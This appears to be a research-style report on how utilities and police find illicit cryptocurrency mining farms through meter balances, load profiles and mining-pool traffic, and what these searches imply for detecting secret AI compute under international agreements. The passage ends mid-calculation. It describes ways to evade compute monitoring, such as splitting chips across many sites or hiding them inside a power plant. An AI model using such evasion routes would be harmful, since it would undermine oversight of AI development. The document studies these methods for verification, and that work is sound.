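# What the search for illicit cryptocurrency mining farms shows about finding hidden AI compute

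## What is an illicit mining farm, and why compare it with a hidden AI cluster?

An illicit mining farm is a site where machines mine cryptocurrency without a required licence, in violation of a ban, or with stolen or misused electricity. Since about 2019, electricity companies and police in Iran, Malaysia, China and several other countries have searched for such farms in houses, shops, warehouses and factories. These are probably the largest searches so far for computers that their owners want to hide.

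Governments may one day agree to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), which depends on large numbers of specialised chips. They would then need a way to detect chips being run in secret, and one method researchers have proposed is monitoring electricity use. Nobody has yet tried this on AI chips under a real agreement, and the search for illicit mining farms is the closest thing to a trial.

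An illicit mining farm resembles a hidden AI cluster partly because its operators try to conceal it. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones that scan rows of shops for unexpected heat and police who use handheld sensors to detect irregular power use. Neighbours also complained of strange bird noises, which came from nature sounds that operators played to cover the noise of the machines. Operators also move between empty shops and deserted houses. Anyone looking for a secret AI cluster would likewise face operators who learn how the search works and change their habits.

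### How mining turns electricity into income

Computers around the world, rather than a central bank, keep bitcoin's ledger of payments. They compete to add the next batch of transactions, called a block. Under bitcoin's rules, known as proof of work, a machine combines the block's data with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a fixed function whose output looks random. If the output falls below a target value, the block is valid and its finder collects newly created coins. Otherwise, the machine changes the number and tries again. This is closer to buying lottery tickets very fast than to solving complex mathematical puzzles, which is how news reports such as DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) usually describe it. A machine's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second.

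The network adjusts the target so that a block appears about every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, however many machines take part. A miner's finances then come down to two lines:

expected income per day = (h / H) × 144 × R × p

electricity cost per day = 24 × P × c

Here h is the miner's hash rate, H is the hash rate of the whole network, R is the reward per block in bitcoins, p is the price of a bitcoin, P is the power draw in kilowatts, and c is the price of a kilowatt-hour. The miner has little control over most of these terms. H rises whenever competitors add machines, the market sets p, and R halves roughly every four years, most recently in April 2024. Anyone can buy an efficient machine, so the remaining way to gain an advantage is to lower c. Blockworks' *Crypto miners keep stealing from this state power company* attributes the winning edge in the business to cheap electricity.

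The same arithmetic is why miners run their machines day and night. A machine that is switched off earns nothing, while the rent continues and the machine's share of the network shrinks. A machine working alone would take decades, on average, to find a block, so miners join a mining pool, which combines many miners' work and shares the reward. Each machine stays connected to the pool over the internet.

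In a case from the Malaysian state of Johor, the stolen electricity was worth most of what the mining farm earned. In July 2026 police seized 71 mining machines from four rented premises, where they had run around the clock for about a month, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) gives the police chief's estimate of the farm's income as 80,000 to 100,000 ringgit, or about €17,200 to €21,500. Antena 3's *Cum fură minerii ilegali de Bitcoin curent*, a Romanian summary of DW's reporting, puts the value of the stolen power at about €14,500. If the three men arrested had paid for it, electricity would have taken between 67% and 84% of the income. The men also earned about 5,000 ringgit each. After paying for electricity and those wages, the farm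 would have made somewhere between a small loss and a modest surplus, before rent and the cost of the machines.

Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, told DW that after a halving "mining only makes sense if your power is extremely cheap or stolen". That seems about right for a few dozen machines in a rented house in Johor, but it is too strong as a general rule, since large American companies mine on power they buy under contract.

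### Theft, misuse and prohibition

What the law forbids differs from country to country, and with it the trace that a farm leaves in an electricity company's books.

Malaysia prosecutes illicit mining farms under its electricity law for stealing power. Mining itself is legal there if the operator registers and passes environmental assessments and energy audits, according to an AFP report in The Standard. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports that two houses are under investigation under section 37(3) of the Electricity Supply Act 1990. The Johor group had tapped the supply directly, bypassing the meters. Engineers call power taken this way a non-technical loss, meaning electricity that leaves the substation but is neither billed nor lost as heat in the company's wires and transformers.

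Iran's main complaint about unlicensed miners is that they misuse subsidised electricity. Voell's *Iranian Authorities Close 1,620 Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining Farms* reports that Iran recognised and licensed mining in July 2019 and required every miner to register by August 2020. An unlicensed miner who runs machines on a household, farm or factory connection may have a working meter and pay every bill, but at a subsidised price that the state meant for other users. The low price makes mining very tempting. CoinGeek's *Illegal crypto mining threatens Iran's power grid* reports that the electricity for one bitcoin in Iran costs $1,324 and that the energy used is up to 155,000 kilowatt-hours. If the two figures belong together, the price is below one US cent per kilowatt-hour, though trade-press figures like these deserve some suspicion. Even licensed farms cannot always run, because the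 government has ordered them to switch off in seasons of shortage, as it did from May to September 2021.

In June 2026 the Iranian authorities were still searching for illicit mining farms and were offering rewards for tips, according to *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026). In December 2026 parliament approved the first article of a bill with heavier penalties, which the deputy energy minister described in IRIB News' *معاون وزیر نیرو*. A first offender would pay the export price for the energy, plus a fine of two to four times that sum. They would also lose the connection for three to six months and the machines permanently. A repeat offender could go to prison. The bill had not yet passed in full when he spoke.

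China went furthest and prohibited mining itself. Eleven authorities issued a joint notice in September 2021. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) reports that the notice defines mining as the use of special machines to calculate and produce virtual currencies. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the notice strictly prohibits new projects on the grounds that mining burns energy, emits carbon and contributes little to the economy. The state planners then put mining on their list of industries to be eliminated, so existing farms were to be phased out too. Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”* mentions that some mines had posed as cloud-computing or data centres to escape supervision. Shanghai responded to that possibility by requiring data-centre operators to check their own halls for mining and sign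 a pledge not to take part in it, under threat of higher electricity prices, in 上海市经济信息化委's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022).

The categories overlap, since many Iranian miners also steal electricity. But a Chinese miner after 2021 could break the rules even if he paid full price for all his electricity, and the power company would then find no unbilled use. The owner of a secret AI cluster would most likely pay in full too, because electricity costs little compared with AI chips.

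### Hidden compute in proposals for AI agreements

Hidden compute here means AI chips running at a site that nobody has declared to the authority entitled to know about it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) discusses unauthorised data centres, which break agreed limits on the size, number or location of large computing facilities. It reviews ten detection methods, assuming that the owner is actively trying to hide the site.

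Energy monitoring is one of five methods that a country could use without the suspect's consent. An inspecting state would obtain grid data through espionage or place its own devices to measure grid activity. It would use the energy reaching a site to estimate how many calculations the chips there perform, and whether the site exceeds the limit. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. They add that an owner could evade monitoring by masking the energy consumption or putting the chips inside a power plant.

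Wasil and colleagues take their precedent for this from economics. Economists have compared China's reported growth in gross domestic product (GDP) with its energy consumption, and have taken the mismatch as a sign that the growth figures were exaggerated. This supports the general idea that power data can expose a false declaration. It is weak support for finding a building, because the economists had no site to locate and worked with national totals, in which a few megawatts would be too small to notice. The search for mining farms is much closer to the task because it has to locate a specific site. Wasil and colleagues do mention mining, but as a precedent for chips that report forbidden uses. Nvidia once sold graphics chips that could detect whether their owner was using them to mine the currency Ethereum.

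Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that electricity use would reveal a secret site. A state that wanted 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a forbidden project could split them among 20 sites of 5,000 and use them all to build one AI system, a practice called distributed training. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they judge too little to be a useful clue. The world already has some 500 data centres above 10 megawatts where such a cluster could sit. They would rather track the chips from the factory onwards, since fewer than 20 plants make them, but they also want some monitoring of data centres. They have a well-resourced state in mind, and think a focus on data centres may be enough for a private company under domestic law.

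### A common scale

Whether 6 megawatts is small depends on what searchers have found elsewhere. Comparing the two kinds of site requires a common measure, and power works for both.

This report assumes that each mining machine draws 3.3 kilowatts. MEXC's *Iran Menyiapkan Rencana Penindakan Baru yang Menargetkan Penambangan Kripto Ilegal*, a repost on a cryptocurrency exchange's site, gives the official Iranian estimate behind that figure, which is 427,000 machines drawing 1,400 megawatts. The source is poor, but the figure fits the Johor case. At 3.3 kilowatts each, 71 machines use about 169,000 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, so the police's loss estimate of $16,600 implies a believable retail price of 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Other cases give lower figures. Machines seized in Tehran province averaged 2.3 kilowatts, according to the local utility. In the Malaysian state of Sarawak, the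 utility alleged that 120 machines used 30,000 ringgit of power a month, which at the Johor price would be less than one kilowatt each. Either those machines were older or the utility underestimated the theft.

AI hardware is measured here in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip and draws about 1 kilowatt, though Scher and Thiergart's numbers imply 1.2. A 100-kilowatt site therefore holds about 30 mining machines or 100 H100-equivalents. Cooling adds to that power draw, by perhaps a tenth in an efficient building and by half in a poor one. Scher and Thiergart also cite a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per watt. After two years at that pace, the same 100 kilowatts would hold about 250 H100-equivalents.

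On this scale, one of their 6-megawatt sites uses as much power as a farm of 1,800 mining machines. The four premises in Johor averaged about 59 kilowatts, a hundredth of that, and the police found them within about a month. One case proves little, especially since the men were stealing electricity and a neighbour may have given them away.

### What counts as finding them

Wasil and colleagues want warning signs that are "early and reliable", meaning that a violation should be detected before it brings an advantage, and that detection should be very likely. Judging the mining record by that standard requires three measures.

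The detection rate is the share of all hidden farms that a search finds in a stated period. Counting machines or power instead of farms can give a very different rate. Suppose a district has one 1-megawatt farm and nine 50-kilowatt farms. Inspectors who find only the largest farm have found 10% of the farms but 69% of the power.

A false alarm is a site flagged as a hidden farm that turns out to be something else, such as a bakery or a cold store. Because farms are rare, even a good test produces many false alarms. If 100 out of 100,000 customers run farms, a test that catches 90% of the farms and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 farms and 999 innocent customers. More than nine in ten visits to flagged sites would then find no farm.

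The smallest detectable size is the size of the smallest farm that a method finds at a stated detection rate, with a tolerable number of false alarms. Smaller farms may have been found by chance, such as after a fire or a dispute with the landlord, but they do not count towards this measure.

Officials seldom publish detection rates, false alarm rates or the smallest farm size they can detect. They usually publish the results of raids. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) is typical, and ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) gives the number of raids as 3,049 up to May 2026. Calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many farms the police missed, and assessing false alarms would require knowing how many visits found no mining. The average of 25 machines per raid does not show the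 smallest detectable size, because it leaves out every farm too small to attract attention.

The Malaysian utility's tally of 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025 can't serve as the total number of illicit farms. AFP's report calls them "suspected" sites, and Azzuhri told DW that the associated loss figure covers only premises that were found and inspected. Dividing the number of raids by this tally would also combine counts of different things from different periods. Recorded cases in Malaysia rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, according to energy ministry figures in Antena 3, but this could mean either that there were about four times as many farms or that the utility got better at finding them.

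## How do electricity companies find a mining farm in their own records?

An electricity company measures the power it sends into each part of its network and the power its customers use. A mining farm that steals electricity creates a gap between those two figures. A farm that pays its bill leaves no gap, but the company may still notice that the farm's power use is unusual for a house or shop.

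### The energy balance

The gap is easiest to see at a distribution transformer, which lowers the voltage for a street or a small group of buildings. If the transformer has its own meter, the company can add up a month of readings and calculate:

unexplained energy = energy supplied − metered sales − expected technical loss

The remainder is the non-technical loss.

Suppose a transformer supplies 60,000 kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month. The customers' meters record 52,000, and the company expects a technical loss of 2,400. That leaves 5,600 kilowatt-hours unexplained. A constant load of 7.8 kilowatts over the month's 720 hours would account for the gap. Two or three mining machines, at 3.3 kilowatts each, would draw about that much.

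The company can read energy supplied and metered sales directly from meters, but it has to calculate the technical loss. The heat lost in a wire equals its resistance times the square of the current, and an old line's resistance may differ from the value on file. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (2024) describes a way to estimate each line's resistance from measurements of power and current, and then calculate the non-technical loss on each line. Such methods can also reveal a tampered meter, because a false power reading doesn't match the voltage and current around it.

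Blazakis and Stavrakakis (2019), in *Efficient Power Theft Detection for Residential Consumers*, tested the energy balance on a simulated network of 1,000 homes and 100 businesses. Customers' meters recorded usage every 15 minutes for six months, and a sum meter at the start of each line measured the total. One line included eight thieves: two homes that bypassed their meters completely, four that bypassed them in part, and two with illegal connections and no smart meter. The unexplained loss on that line stood out. On a line without thieves, it stayed below a tenth of the technical loss, and they thought even this might come from computational errors. A real company would have a harder time, because the simulation software had details of every wire in the network and its figures for technical losses were about as accurate as possible.

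The method also requires every customer in the area to have a smart meter and the meters' clocks to agree, as Shakoor (2024) points out in *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection*, a review from Arak University in Iran. If some meters report an hour late, comparing hourly readings will show gaps where nobody is stealing electricity.

Even a real gap may have an innocent cause. *Causal Analysis and Control of Line Loss*, a Chinese study of transformer areas, sorts the causes by comparing the daily loss rate with its calculated value. A rate that is too high and fluctuates suggests theft. If the rate is too high but fairly steady, the meter at the transformer is probably wrong. A rate that fluctuates around the calculated value suggests the clocks are out of sync, and a negative rate means the company has undercounted its own supply.

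A mining farm fits these rules badly because it draws the same power day and night, so the loss it causes could look steady enough to pass for a faulty meter. The company could still tell them apart by measuring the loss in kilowatt-hours rather than as a percentage. The loss from a meter that misreads by a fixed percentage rises and falls with the total supply, while the loss from a farm stays about the same.

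The company then has to work out which customer is responsible. *基于互信息图与邻接特征的非高损线路窃电检测方法* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study with the state electricity company in Hunan, measures how closely each customer's hourly use tracks the hourly loss on the line. If a tampered meter misses half of a customer's consumption, the loss rises whenever that customer's recorded use rises. Zhou, Yang and colleagues designed the method for lines with ordinary losses, because most existing methods concentrate on lines with very high losses. On an ordinary line, changes in load and metering errors can easily hide a short or occasional theft. Mining farms are again hard to detect this way, because their load varies little except when the machines start or stop.

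### The smallest theft that shows up

Losses vary from month to month even when nobody steals, so a company can't investigate every small gap. Suppose that the unexplained energy normally varies with a standard deviation of σ, expressed as a share of the energy supplied, and that the company investigates only gaps above three standard deviations. The smallest constant theft that crosses the threshold is then:

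smallest visible theft = 3 × σ × average load

The transformer in the example carries 83 kilowatts on average. With a σ of 2%, the threshold is 5 kilowatts, the load of one to two mining machines. The theft of 7.8 kilowatts is well above that.

Suppose instead that the company has a meter only at a substation, which supplies many transformers and carries 20 megawatts. Random errors partly cancel out over so many customers, so σ might be only 0.5%, but the threshold is still 300 kilowatts, or about 90 machines. All 71 machines from the Johor case would together have drawn about 234 kilowatts, which is below that threshold, although any one of the four premises would have been obvious at a transformer like the one above. Both values of σ are assumptions, but the general conclusion that the location of the meters matters more than their accuracy doesn't depend on them.

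A theft exactly at the threshold has an even chance of being noticed in a given month, because random variation shrinks the gap as often as it widens it. If the variation follows a bell curve, a theft must be about 4.3 standard deviations to have a 90% chance of being noticed that month, which is 7 kilowatts at the transformer and 430 kilowatts at the substation.

Averaging twelve months of readings would cut the random variation by a factor of about 3.5 and lower the transformer's threshold to 1.4 kilowatts. But averaging reduces only errors that change from month to month. If the company's map assigns a customer to the wrong transformer, the same false gap appears every month, and averaging won't remove it.

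The company could also lower the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. With a threshold of three standard deviations, about 135 out of 100,000 transformers with no illicit use would trigger an alarm by chance each month. With two, about 2,300 would.

### Tianjin and Zhenjiang

A case in Tianjin, China, shows how the energy balance can reveal a large theft. The power company noticed sudden increases in the loss on one line, up to 28%. South China Morning Post's *Tianjin police seize 600 bitcoin mining computers* reports that investigators found a short-circuited junction box at the suspect's meter and police seized 600 mining machines and eight large fans.

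The figures are plausible. Mining machines of that period used 25 to 50 kilowatt-hours a day, according to the power company in the Zhenjiang case below, so 600 of them would draw between 0.6 and 1.3 megawatts. If nearly all the loss was theft, the line carried between 2 and 4.5 megawatts, which is reasonable for a line serving a local district. The farm was taking more than a quarter of that, which is enough to detect without a carefully chosen threshold.

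The theft in Zhenjiang, a city in Jiangsu province, was larger and took longer to resolve. Yicai Global's *Jiangsu Police Bust Crypto Collective That Stole USD2.9 Million in Electricity* (2019) reports that several buildings with low meter readings had been using vast amounts of electricity since 2018. The power company couldn't find the cause, suspected theft and told the police in March 2019. Teng's *13 Arrested for Stealing $3 Million of Electricity to Mine BTC* adds that the company had noticed abnormal line loss at some factories.

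Police investigated for about two months and raided the farm on 20 May. They confiscated around 4,000 machines and found that the gang had rented nine factories to house them, according to Global Times' *Chinese police seize 4,000 Bitcoin mining computers over electricity theft* (2019). One suspect, surnamed Lan, told police that he started with ten machines in 2017 and made money in Yunnan before moving to Zhenjiang. The power company valued the stolen electricity at nearly 20 million yuan, or $2.9 million. South China Morning Post's *China police pull plug on bitcoin miners after US$3 million power tip-off* reports that police called it the province's largest electricity theft by value. Most accounts give 22 arrests, but Teng gives 13.

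The Zhenjiang farm's 4,000 machines, using 25 to 50 kilowatt-hours a day each, would draw between 4 and 8 megawatts in total. That range includes the 6-megawatt sites that Scher and Thiergart think would leave a searcher little evidence, although the farm was spread over nine buildings, each drawing roughly half a megawatt to one megawatt. The power company noticed the farm because its operators weren't paying for the electricity.

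The theft still took a while to notice. TechNode's *Chinese police bust bitcoin mining ring that stole electricity worth 3 million* (2019) dates the start of the spike in electricity use to the year before the report to police, and Teng dates the start of the theft to March 2017. Such a long theft is hard to reconcile with the value of the stolen power, 20 million yuan. At an assumed industrial price of 0.7 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that buys about 29 million kilowatt-hours, which 4,000 machines would use in five to nine months. If the theft lasted two years, most of the machines must have arrived late.

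### When the farm pays its bill

If the machines in the worked example had run through a working meter, metered sales would have been 57,600 kilowatt-hours instead of 52,000, and the unexplained energy would have been zero. A fully metered farm of any size, including the Iranian and Chinese farms that pay their bills, produces no unexplained energy.

The company then has to rely on the load profile, the pattern of a customer's use over hours, days and seasons. Mining machines run at a constant rate, so a mining farm's use is nearly flat, with no dip at night or at weekends. Engineers can express this as the ratio of average load to peak load, which is close to 1 for a mining farm and much lower for most homes. They can also check whether how much power a customer uses, and when, fits the customer's tariff class, such as household, commercial or agricultural.

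A single mining machine greatly changes a home's electricity use. If a home averages 1 kilowatt and peaks at 5, its ratio of average to peak use is 0.2. Adding one machine raises the average to 4.3 kilowatts and the peak to 8.3, so the ratio rises to about 0.5. Monthly use more than quadruples, from 720 to about 3,100 kilowatt-hours. This agrees with Shakoor's judgement that first-time miners in Iran, who typically run one machine on a household connection, are easy to find. The company only has to compare their use with the same period of the previous year.

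Mining machines are much harder to find in a factory. Fifteen of them would add only 10% to the electricity use of a plant that averages 500 kilowatts, and the owner can hide even that increase. Shakoor describes owners who shut down their less profitable production lines and run mining machines in their place, or who mine during holidays, so their total use hardly changes. In Iran this kind of misuse also exploits the industrial and agricultural tariffs, which gives the customers who can hide mining most easily a motive to do it.

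*Mining behavior detection method based on electric power data and storage medium*, a patent by Chinese inventors, turns the flat profile into a simple rule. It flags a customer whose daily use, over a set number of days, averages more than a standard level for mining and fluctuates less than a set amount. A separate test for customers linked to a power plant compares the electricity that the plant generates with the amount it delivers to the grid. This test could be relevant to AI compute because Wasil and colleagues suggest that the owner of a secret AI cluster could put the chips inside a power plant. The cluster's electricity would never pass through the grid, but the plant would deliver that much less than it generated. The inspector would need honest generation figures, which a state hiding the cluster might not provide.

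Flat electricity use is a less reliable sign of mining at large commercial sites. *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets* (Majumder, Aravena and Xie, 2024) covers legal mines in Texas, each with a capacity of at least 75 megawatts. Between spring and October 2022, the mines in its data together used an average of 371 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 71 megawatts, or 19% of the average. Growth in the industry during those months may account for part of that variation. The rest came largely from mines that usually ran near full power but sometimes cut back sharply.

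The Texas grid charges large customers for transmission according to their use during a few peak quarter-hours between June and September, so the mines had good reason to cut back at those times. Majumder and colleagues calculate that a 500-megawatt mine running at full load through those intervals would pay almost $30 million a year. The mines also cut back when electricity prices were high. On summer days their consumption tended to fall as the temperature rose, while total consumption in Texas went up.

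A miner in a Malaysian shop or an Iranian house has no such incentive. He could switch off his machines at times to look like an ordinary business, but this would be expensive. A farm that ran ten hours each weekday, like a small workshop, would lose 70% of its mining time.

### Tests on meter data

Published tests don't clearly show how well load profiles identify mining farms, because they usually look for something else or use artificial examples of theft. Many use the same two datasets, one from an Irish smart-meter trial and the other from State Grid, China's largest electricity company.

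*Power theft identification method based on MTF dimension promotion and residual network* describes a method that turns each customer's daily electricity use into an image and trains a neural network to tell thieves from honest customers. The paper reports an accuracy of 94.31% on State Grid's data, but accuracy alone doesn't show how well the method finds thieves. If 5% of the customers in a sample were thieves, a program that labelled everyone honest would be 95% accurate but would find none of the thieves.

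A network trained on ordinary thieves could also miss a mining farm. The study found that honest customers' electricity use follows the seasons and holidays, while thieves' use looks disordered. A mining farm's use is neither seasonal nor disordered. If the farm steals only part of its power and its meter records the rest, the recorded use may be unusually regular.

A closer parallel is indoor cannabis growing, which also needs a lot of electricity on a regular schedule. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *基于居民用户用电行为分析的室内大麻种植检测*, simulated a growing room in a laboratory to obtain its load profile. They then compared how the power use of growers and ordinary households is distributed over different frequencies, such as daily and faster cycles. Their method could rule out normal homes in the Irish household data, which supports the idea that regularity is a useful clue. But the growers' load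 profile came from a laboratory, so the study provides little evidence of how many real growers the method would find.

Zheng, Ma and Huang (2025), who work for State Grid's Shanghai company, take a more general approach in *Research on Abnormal Power User Identification Model*. Their neural network learns from the amount and type of each customer's electricity use and classifies the customer as normal or abnormal. They report that it separates the two groups effectively, but "abnormal" is a broad category, so an inspector would still have to find out what the customer was doing.

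In the Iranian review, which deals with mining directly, Shakoor describes a method that first selects customers whose use has risen noticeably, then applies a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that a computer learns from examples. The tests use smart-meter readings such as voltage, power and power factor, which measures how well the current keeps in step with the voltage. The main problem is a high rate of false alarms, because water pumps and even electric heaters produce similar readings. This is a serious weakness in a country with many irrigation pumps on cheap agricultural power.

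Engineers have also tried to recognise mining machines by harmonics, the small distortions that their power supplies add to the current. Shakoor reports that this method has the same problem with false alarms. The distortions from many devices also merge on a shared line, so the company would need measuring equipment at every customer's premises.

Combining the two methods should reduce false alarms. Blazakis and Stavrakakis look at individual customers only on lines where the energy balance shows an unexplained loss. They reduce 17,568 readings per home to ten numbers that retain 95% of the variation, then group similar homes so that unusual ones stand out. Before doing so, they set aside homes with zero recorded use and homes whose occupants are nearly always away. Those homes would be some of the best places to start a search for mining, since the meter in an empty house would read near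 zero if a farm there bypassed it completely. The procedure would also miss a farm whose operator pays for all its power, because its line would show no unexplained loss.

### Malaysia's campaign

Tenaga Nasional Berhad, Malaysia's national electricity company, has used most of these methods together. In November 2025 the energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, gave parliament the company's tally of 13,827 premises from 2020 to August 2025. The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025) puts the company's loss over that period at 4.57 billion ringgit, about $1.1 billion.

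The company's closest equivalent to the worked example is the "Distribution Transformer Meter" programme, described in The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). Meters at distribution substations measure the power going out, so that engineers can look for unusual patterns and for energy that customers' meters fail to record. The programme was still a pilot in November 2025, so for most of the period covered by the minister's figures, the company probably could not calculate a balance for every transformer and had to rely on coarser readings and other clues.

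Tenaga Nasional also keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises, and uses it to decide where to inspect. Daily Express' *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft* (2025) quotes the ministry as saying that the database holds "complete records" of these people. The names are useful because a tenant found at one farm may later rent another building and mine there.

A company's search of its records works less well when the tenant's name is missing from the electricity account. Fadillah told parliament in February 2026 that some owners never transfer the account and end up liable for unpaid bills of hundreds of thousands of ringgit. In May his deputy, Abdul Rahman Mohamad, advised landlords to put accounts in their tenants' names. This protects the landlord and would also give the company a better record of who is using the power.

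When the company has a suspect, it raids the premises with other agencies. According to The Vibes, these include the police, the tax authority, the anti-corruption commission, the communications regulator and local councils.

The campaign's most detailed figures are for smart meters. Malay Mail's *Surge in power theft cases reflects better tech, not more crime* (2026) reports that Peninsular Malaysia had 5.56 million of them by 2025. Among customers with smart meters, the company detected 379 cases of electricity theft in 2021, 647 in 2022, 909 in 2023, 1,298 in 2024 and 1,900 in 2025. Fadillah attributed the increase to better detection. That may well be right, but the company was also installing more smart meters, which would have increased the number of cases among smart-meter users even if detection had not improved.

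Even if every smart-meter case had been a mining farm, these cases would account for less than 1% of the company's losses to mining. There were 5,133 of them over five years, and they cost the company 41 million ringgit in total, or about 8,000 ringgit each. The company lost an average of about 330,000 ringgit at each of the 13,827 mining premises, some forty times as much.

Very quick detection could explain a low loss per case. In May 2026 officials inspected two houses suspected of stealing power for mining, and estimated the loss at 34,000 ringgit a month, or 17,000 per house. At that rate, a farm's losses would reach 8,000 ringgit in two weeks and 330,000 in 19 months, although a few very large farms may have raised the 330,000 average. Most of the smart-meter cases were therefore probably ordinary thefts by homes and small businesses, and most of the large mining losses must have been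 found in some other way.

The loss figures depend on how long the company thinks each theft lasted. For the two houses, officials said the loss could exceed 200,000 ringgit over six months, which is the monthly estimate multiplied by six. An inspector can measure what a farm draws on the day of the raid, but often has to guess when the theft began. Abdul Rahman also put the national loss from mining theft at 700 million ringgit a year. The earlier total implies roughly 800 million a year, but the difference is too small to show that theft has declined.

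The number of seized machines is another reason to be cautious about the company's estimate. At the Johor price of 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a loss of $1.1 billion corresponds to about 11 billion kilowatt-hours. Between 2022 and May 2026 the authorities seized 75,578 machines, which at 3.3 kilowatts each would have to run continuously for five years to use that much. The two counts cover different periods, and cooling would account for some of the electricity, but neither seems enough to explain the difference. Either operators removed a large share of their machines before the police arrived, or the company overestimated how much electricity they stole.

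## What do internet traffic, heat, noise and informants add?

A farm that pays for all its electricity leaves no gap in the power company's accounts, but its machines still need an internet connection and give off heat and noise. Neighbours, landlords and electricians may also learn about it. In autumn 2021 Chinese provinces searched mainly by examining internet traffic, which can reveal even a single machine if it connects to a known mining pool.

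### Why a mining machine has to stay online

Most miners and pools exchange messages in a format called Stratum. *Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol* (Recabarren and Carbunar, 2017) records and analyses these messages. A mining machine first registers with the pool under its owner's account name. The pool sends back a job, which contains the data for a new block, and a difficulty, which sets how rare a result must be before the machine reports it. Each reported result is called a share. Very few shares meet bitcoin's own target, but the pool uses them to measure how much work the machine has done and pays accordingly.

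A mining machine can't work offline on one job for a day. Each block includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so when someone finds a block, about every ten minutes, everyone else's job becomes worthless. The pool rejects shares that arrive too late, and a disconnected machine earns nothing until it gets a new job.

The average time between shares depends on the difficulty and on the machine's hash rate:

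seconds per share = difficulty × 2³² / hash rate

Recabarren and Carbunar's test machine, an Antminer S7, made 4.73 trillion guesses per second. At the pool's starting difficulty of 1,024, it would send a share about every 0.93 seconds. After about 50 shares, the pool raised the difficulty and the shares became less frequent. The pool can set a difficulty 20 times as high for a machine that is 20 times as fast, so the faster machine need not generate more internet traffic.

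Mining generates very little traffic. Recabarren and Carbunar captured 138 megabytes from machines in the United States and Venezuela over a total of 39 days. That averages 0.3 kilobits per second, or about 1 if the recording time was a third as long. An ordinary internet phone call uses tens of kilobits per second. A network operator looking for heavy users would not notice a mining farm, so it has to look at where the traffic goes.

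### From an internet address to a building

An internet provider's logs typically record the time of each connection, the internet protocol (IP) addresses at both ends and the port, a number that identifies the service in use. Recabarren and Carbunar note that these records are enough to identify mining, because the addresses and ports of mining pools are well known. Public pools can hardly keep them secret, since new miners need them to join.

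A provider could use a short list of addresses to recognise most miners who connect to a pool directly. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the ten largest pools for each currency they examined had over 92% of that currency's total hash rate in November 2023. They registered with these pools and collected 124 service addresses.

The logs can also give a rough idea of a farm's size. Recabarren and Carbunar timed the first 50 or so messages after a machine connected, when they knew the difficulty, and used the formula above to work out its hash rate. From one estimate a day, they predicted the machine's daily earnings with an average error of about −9.5%. Encrypting the messages would not have prevented this, because the method needs only their timing. They tested the method on one model of machine and one pool. They presented it as a danger to miners, noting that police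 in Venezuela hunted miners to extort money or take their equipment. A government searching for farms could also use it, and then estimate their power consumption from the hash rate.

A university or company often puts hundreds of computers behind one public IP address, so the internet provider can identify the institution but not the room. A 2022 guide for universities from Guangdong's higher education society, *虚拟货币“挖矿”活动防治指南*, explains how to find the computer itself. It advises network managers to record which internal computer used the public address at which time, and to require people to use the network under their real names. The society also supplied a list of mining pool addresses to block. Managers could look for computers that requested a pool's domain name, or that contacted suspicious foreign addresses at regular intervals outside working hours.

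Internet providers already know the location of the homes and businesses they connect. The Block's *China's escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) describes a photograph of what appeared to be a government list from Shanghai. The list matched miners' IP addresses to the pools they used and the currencies they were probably mining, mostly Ether, Ethereum's currency. All the miners' addresses shown belonged to customers of China Telecom, a state-owned provider. Some miners said in chat groups that their providers had called to question them and then sent staff to inspect the premises.

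Investigators could then look up the electricity account for the same premises, as Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) explains. Combining traffic and electricity records would make the load profile much more useful. A flat load might come from a cold store or a pump, but neither needs to connect to a mining pool. According to Huanqiu, China's September 2021 notice and related rules assigned telecoms authorities to check mining traffic and power companies to watch for abnormal electricity use. Banks were to look for unusual flows of money.

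### Jiangsu's figures

In October 2021 the communications regulator of Jiangsu, the province that includes Zhenjiang, published the results of a scan for cryptocurrency mining. The scan found 4,502 IP addresses involved in mining and 136.77 megabits per second of traffic related to mining pools, according to Forkast's *China’s Jiangsu province works to wipe out covert crypto mining*. The regulator put the miners' electricity use at 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day and their combined hash rate at more than 10 petahashes, or 10,000 trillion guesses, per second.

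Dividing these figures gives:

- total power: 260,000 / 24 = 10,800 kilowatts, or 10.8 megawatts
- power per address: 10,800 / 4,502 = 2.4 kilowatts
- traffic per address: 136,770 / 4,502 = 30 kilobits per second
- power per trillion guesses per second: 10,800,000 / 10,000 = 1,080 watts

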